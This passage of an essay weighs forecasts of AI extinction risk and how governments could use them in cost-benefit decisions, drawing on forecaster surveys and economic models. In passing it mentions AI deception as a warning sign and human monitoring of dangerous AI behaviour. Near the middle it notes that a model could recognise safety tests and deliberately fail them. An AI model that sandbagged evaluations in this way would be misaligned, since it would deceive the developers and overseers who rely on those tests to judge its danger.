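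Knowing the answer to the best real question, which was about AI causing large-scale deaths with an ineffective response, would remove 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction. The best of ten popular AI questions from two forecasting sites would remove 0.28%. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, but knowing the answer to even the best of them would leave forecasters with nearly all of their original uncertainty.

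Eleven concerned experts also judged some of the questions. They put the risk at 16.8% on average, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters. Multiplying these averages by the average change that each group expected gives a rough picture of what four of the events would do:

| If this happens | Superforecasters, from 0.25% | Experts, from 16.8% |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, travel, housing or the internet | 3.4% | 32% |
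| AI gives a serious warning of deception | 0.8% | 18% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | 0.5% | 13% |
| Investment in AI is high but signs of safety are poor | 0.3% | 71% |

Both groups ranked the first event as the most informative of those that could happen by 2030. It would cut the gap between their forecasts from about 67-fold to less than tenfold. The last event would more than triple the gap, because experts would take it as a sign of catastrophe and superforecasters would barely react. The superforecasters generally looked for evidence that AI had done concrete harm, while the experts also considered AI's capabilities and whether developers had made it safe.

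McCaslin and colleagues warn against relying on the individual ratings. Only four to six experts judged each question, so one strong opinion could push a question to the top. A question about AI making purchases on its own, which the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half of an earlier ranking, came second among the experts' questions for 2030. All the experts were worried and all the superforecasters were sceptical, so the study can't separate the effect of forecasting skill from the effect of already believing that the risk is high or low. The real test is whether, if some of the events happen, the participants change their estimates by as much as they said they would.

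### The panel as a continuing test

LEAP surveys many of the same people repeatedly, which makes it possible to check whether they revise their forecasts consistently. A consistent forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of their own next revision. If a panel keeps revising its forecasts in the same direction, it is probably adjusting too slowly to new evidence.

There are early signs of this. In spring 2026, LEAP's organisers repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI would matter by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. One rise proves little, but in the same survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete,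 with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began.

Small differences in a question's wording can decide which forecasters get credit. In the ninth survey, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. This did not count because the models had already been released, so a forecaster who had correctly expected governments to step in would have received no credit for it.

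The LEAP question closest to a test of judgments about danger is whether AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If it happens, superforecasters will score slightly better than experts, and both will score better than the public. Yet in the XPT, superforecasters saw far less risk of extinction than experts did. The two groups mainly disagree about how an event of that size could lead to the death of nearly everyone, and scoring their forecasts of the event would not show which group is right.

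## What does a decision-maker need from an estimate?

A government considering a safety measure has to know whether the risk of extinction is high enough to justify the measure, and how much of that risk the measure would remove. It can often make the decision without an exact probability of extinction.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability of extinction without the measure, r the fraction by which the measure would cut it, L the loss if extinction happens, and C the cost. The measure is worth taking if

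p × r × L > C

The break-even probability is therefore C / (r × L). A measure might cost $1 trillion (C) and cut the risk by 10% (r). If the loss is 8.2 billion lives, valued at $1 million each, L is $8,200 trillion and the break-even probability is 1 / (0.1 × 8,200), or about 0.12%.

At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the measure prevents an expected loss of $3.1 trillion, and at ESPAI's 5% it prevents $41 trillion. Both are more than the measure costs, so it is worth adopting at either probability, even though one is 13 times the other. ESPAI's figure also covers disempowerment, but the measure would still be worth its cost if extinction made up a fortieth of the 5%. At one in 30 million, however, the measure prevents an expected loss of about $27 million, which is far less than it costs.

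Every input is open to dispute. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, according to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. Using that value for everyone would lower the break-even probability to 0.012%. The result depends just as much on r:

| Cut in the risk (r) | Break-even probability | Worth $1 trillion at 0.38%? | Worth $1 trillion at 5%? |
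|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.024% | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 0.12% | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | 1.2% | No | Yes |
| 0.1% | 12% | No | No |

The main surveys ask about p but not r. Some parts of r are easier to study than extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests measuring, for example, how reliably people detect dangerous AI behaviour in time and how often they then stop it. If a monitoring scheme caught half of the dangerous cases that would otherwise go unnoticed, and people could stop a fifth of the cases it caught, r would be 10%. Applying such results to extinction still requires assumptions about unobserved future AI systems.

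Jones, an economist, models how much the United States should spend on reducing the risk, taking into account how effective the spending would be. The main case assumes a 1% risk over the next decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, even with no value placed on future generations. If spending is only a fifth as effective, or if the risk is 0.1%, the best amount is zero.

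Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random. Spending at least 1% of GDP was best in 65% of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33%. These shares depend partly on the ranges Jones chose for the inputs. The risk was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 2%, so only one run in 20 had a risk below 0.1%.

Jones assumes people will build advanced AI. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether they should, since AI could bring either enormous wealth or immediate extinction. With economic growth of 30% a year and a 3% discount rate, the highest acceptable extinction risk is 0.28%. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028%, but the tabulated results show this is an error.) That threshold depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. A somewhat slower loss raises the threshold to 45%, and a somewhat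 faster one lowers it to about 0.001%. In the XPT's follow-up survey, superforecasters gave extinction a 1% chance if AGI arrived by 2070, and AI experts gave it 6%. Both figures lie between 0.28% and 45%, so whether to build advanced AI depends more on the value of extra wealth than on which group is right.

### The risk with the measure and without it

The product p × r is the risk without the measure minus the risk with it. The most direct way to get it is to ask the same people for both probabilities. A single unconditional estimate mixes the two.

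For example, a forecaster might think that the risk is 5% without a certain law and 0.5% with it, and that legislators are 90% likely to pass it. The unconditional estimate is then 0.95%, which is low because the forecaster expects legislators to act. A legislator who reads that figure may conclude that the danger is too small to need a law, although the law would cut the risk by 4.5 percentage points.

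A reader commenting on an essay about AI risk estimates gives the example of a large asteroid heading for Earth. People would probably try to divert it, so a forecast that assumes they succeed could put the chance of impact close to zero. It would be a mistake to cancel the diversion because of that forecast. The reader thinks the problem is worse for AI because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them, which leaves no clear case of "no mitigation" to compare with. But a government does not need such a case, because it can compare the risk if a particular bill passes with the risk if current law continues.

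Even a pair of estimates can mislead if forecasters treat the measure's adoption as evidence about the world. Suppose legislators will pass a law if, and only if, there is a frightening AI accident. After an accident, the risk of extinction is 12% without the law and 8% with it. Without an accident, the risk is 1%. A forecaster should then answer 8% when asked for the risk if the law passes, and 1% when asked for the risk if it does not. These answers make the law appear to increase the risk eightfold, although it would cut the risk after an accident by a third. The question should therefore ask forecasters to imagine that a coin toss decides whether the law passes, with everything else unchanged.

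The decision also depends on the period the estimates cover. The XPT medians for AI extinction by 2030 were 0.0001% for superforecasters and 0.02% for AI experts. If the $1 trillion measure cut only the risk up to 2030, it would prevent an expected loss of $820 million by the superforecasters' estimate and $164 billion by the experts', so both groups should reject it. Both should accept it if it cut the risk up to 2100 by the same fraction. A law that expires in 2030 might still lower the later risk, for example by giving researchers time to make AI safer, so both estimates should cover the whole period in which the law could have an effect.

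Researchers have collected conditional estimates for a less extreme danger than extinction. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Participants also estimated the risk in 2028 under various mitigation scenarios, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. A health ministry can use estimates like these to compare safeguards, which it could not do with the 0.3% alone.

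Karger and colleagues proposed that forecasters in existential-risk tournaments also judge how much particular measures would help. At a conference in June 2026, reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Karger argued that researchers too often start from the academic literature rather than from questions that policymakers care about. Juliette Kayyem, a former homeland security official, told the same audience that success in a disaster is measured by the harm avoided. The pair of estimates forecasts how much harm a measure would avoid.

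### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to using any of these figures for p in such a calculation. They accept forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, but argue that a government has to justify burdensome restrictions to the people affected, and that it can't use a probability to do so unless someone can explain where the number came from.

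An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. AI extinction has no good reference class, since we can't learn from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A reliable theory could make up for the missing cases. Astronomers, for example, can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones, and physicists can calculate how big an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. We have no comparable theory of technological progress and government.

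That leaves personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record of predicting elections is little reason to trust a forecaster on extinction, and that ordinary scoring rules hardly detect exaggerated small risks. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives a number below 1%. Showing that this person is worse than a perfect forecaster would take about 100 million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with the Brier score. This matters for policy because a one-in-a-million risk could be reported as 1%, which is above the 0.12% threshold.

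These numbers are enormous because the imagined events have true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so very few are rare. A test using only rare events would expose the flaw much sooner. If someone gives 1% to each of 500 unrelated events and none happens, the forecasts are almost certainly too high, because correct forecasts would have less than a 1% chance of that result. But such a test could not show that someone who is good at forecasting ordinary rare events is also good at forecasting extinction, so the objection about reference classes still applies.

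A government that rejects these probabilities still has to decide whether to adopt the $1 trillion measure. If it accepts the other inputs but rejects the measure as too expensive, it is implicitly guessing, in the way AI Impacts describes, that the risk is below 0.12%. That guess has no reference class or theory to support it either. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noticed that they call the risk unknowable but then say that restricting AI development is likely to increase it.

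Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reply that imperfect estimates are often good enough, because the decision depends only on whether the risk exceeds some low value. They combine Ord's figures for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and conclude that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within a decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They treat Ord's 10% for AI as the probability of an event that kills at least five billion people, though his definition includes futures in which most people survive. The true figure could therefore be a good deal lower, but this would change decisions only about measures that are narrowly justified at the higher figure.

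### How low can the bar go?

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that demanding solid probabilities before taking the danger seriously gets risk management backwards. The worse a possible failure is, he says, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the whole species.

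Price also argues that people dispute probabilities in fields other than AI. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000, while its engineers put the rate at about one in 100. Nobody had large statistical trials to settle the matter, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

Price disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about who has to prove their case. Price puts the burden on those who dismiss the danger, because if they are wrong, eight billion people could die. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want restrictions, because restrictions take away people's freedom based on beliefs that others can reasonably reject. The break-even rule includes the harm from both mistakes, as L and C. It also shows that a probability high enough to justify one measure may be too low to justify another.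 At Price's one in 10 million, a measure that cuts the risk by 10% is worth about $82 million, which would pay for a good deal of research but is far too little to justify a worldwide halt to AI development.

The obvious objection is that enormous stakes could justify almost anything. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens a disaster so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing the wallet over. Price answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a good reply to the comparison with the mugger, but it relies on the estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

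A better answer is that the measure must be more likely to prevent the disaster than to cause it. If a restriction has a 55% chance of cutting the risk by 10% and a 45% chance of raising it by 10%, perhaps by driving development to less careful countries, the expected cut is only 1%, and the break-even probability rises from 0.12% to 1.2%. If the two chances are equal, no probability of extinction justifies the cost. The same reasoning rules out paying the mugger unless there is reason to think that paying makes the disaster less likely.

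The objection is stronger when L includes everyone who might ever live. If that made the loss a million times larger, the break-even probability would fall to about one in 820 million, and even the estimate of one in 30 million would justify spending $1 trillion. Shulman and Thornley think this argument goes too far, because governments that followed it would impose extreme burdens on people today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that. They count only the present generation and still conclude that governments should spend much more.

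Budgets are also limited. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if averting each one would be worth the cost on its own. For example, ten measures that each cost 15% of national income might each be worth the cost, but no country could pay for all ten.

### When the calculation may be wrong

A very small probability should not always reassure a government. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk assessment gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, then

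P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report estimates the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

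Such mistakes happen. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also describe a safety argument for a particle collider in New York that relied on Earth's survival so far. Any observer would see that their planet had survived, however dangerous the universe was, but the collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed the problem.

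Correcting for possible errors in reasoning matters mostly for tiny estimates. A person who calculates an AI extinction risk of one in 30 million, but thinks there is a 5% chance that the reasoning is flawed, in which case the risk is 3%, should put the overall risk at 0.15%. That is 45,000 times the original estimate and above the 0.12% threshold. If someone else calculates a 5% risk, but there is an even chance that the reasoning is worthless and the risk is really 0.01%, the overall risk is about 2.5%, or half the original estimate.

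This correction does not automatically apply to survey answers. The college graduates whose median answer was one in 30 million had not published a calculation that might contain an error. A careful forecaster will already have allowed for being wrong, so a second allowance would count the same doubt twice. The correction also relies on a guess about the risk if the argument is flawed, as Ord and colleagues admit. Narayanan and Kapoor draw the opposite lesson from the same problem. They argue that no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong, so every final estimate must be partly a guess and is therefore a poor basis for policy.

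Ord and colleagues recommend looking for independent arguments. If two independent safety arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. An AI developer might argue both that its model cannot carry out a dangerous task and that the company would detect and stop an attempt. These arguments are less independent than they look if both rely on tests that the model could recognise and deliberately fail.

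### Choosing with a range

A government may be willing to accept a range of probabilities but not to settle on one. It should adopt the measure if the whole range lies above the break-even probability and reject it if the whole range lies below. It needs a further rule only when the range includes the break-even probability.

One such rule, called maximin, is to choose the option with the best worst case. The worst case is the top of the range, so the government should take the measure under this rule whenever the top exceeds the break-even probability. Another rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose worst possible mistake would lose the least. Suppose the risk could be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.2%. If the government pays for the $1 trillion measure and the risk is 0.01%, it has wasted about $0.92 trillion. If it refuses and the risk is 0.2%, it has missed a net benefit of $0.64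 trillion. Paying could lead to the larger loss, so the government should refuse under this rule. For a simple choice like this one, minimax regret amounts to comparing the middle of the range with the break-even probability.

| Range for p | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.1% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.01% to 0.2% | Take the measure | Refuse |
| 0.01% to 5% | Take the measure | Take the measure |

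Both rules depend on the ends of the range, so one adviser with an extreme opinion can change the decision. A government willing to say how plausible it finds each probability can instead use the mean weighted by plausibility. If it thinks 0.38% and one in 30 million are equally likely to be right, the mean is 0.19% and the measure passes. The geometric mean of the odds is about one in 89,000, and the measure fails. The ordinary mean is the right one here because the expected loss is the average of the losses under the two possibilities. It is also more useful for this decision than the median, which Narayanan and Kapoor say might better express what uncertain forecasters believe, even though scoring rules reward them for reporting their mean.

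Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The other benefits of these policies cover their cost, so their break-even probability is zero. If the $1 trillion measure also prevented $0.9 trillion of damage from cyberattacks, its net cost would be $0.1 trillion and its break-even probability would fall to 0.012%. Policies with a break-even probability of zero are the easiest to defend, but they may not be enough if the risk is high. The commenter who noticed the essay's confidence about restrictions asked for policies that would also help in that case.

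### When is a better estimate worth paying for?

More research on p helps with a decision only if it could change what the government does. If the risk is either 0.38% or 5%, the government should take the $1 trillion measure in both cases, so finding out the true figure is worth nothing for that decision. If the risk is instead equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.2%, the mean is 0.105%, so without more information the government should reject the measure. A study that revealed the true figure would have an even chance of showing that the measure has a net benefit of $0.64 trillion, so the study would be worth up to $0.32 trillion.

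McCaslin and colleagues calculated a value of information that measures how much an event would change beliefs, whether or not it would change decisions. Their superforecasters should already favour the $1 trillion measure at their estimate of 0.25%, so an event that raised the estimate to 3.4% would not change that decision. The same event would change their decision on a measure that cost $50 trillion and halved the risk, because that measure breaks even at a probability of 1.2%.

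Studying how much a measure would reduce the risk (r) may be worth more than running another survey about the size of the risk (p). At a risk of 0.38%, the $1 trillion measure is worth its cost if it cuts the risk by 10%, but not if it cuts it by 1%. If those two reductions are equally likely, finding out which is right would be worth about $0.34 trillion.

Experiments can narrow the range of people's estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a randomised trial of whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. After seeing the results and one another's forecasts, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the range of estimates narrowed notably. It is unclear how much of this was due to the trial, since people may also move towards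 the group's answers when they see them. The forecasters thought an outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement in skill. A health ministry could decide beforehand whether a doubling would justify new safeguards, and so whether to pay for the next trial.

Waiting for a study can reduce a measure's benefit. Suppose the measure would be only half as effective by the time the study of r was finished. Taking the measure at once has an expected net benefit of $0.71 trillion, compared with $0.28 trillion for waiting and taking it only if the study is favourable.
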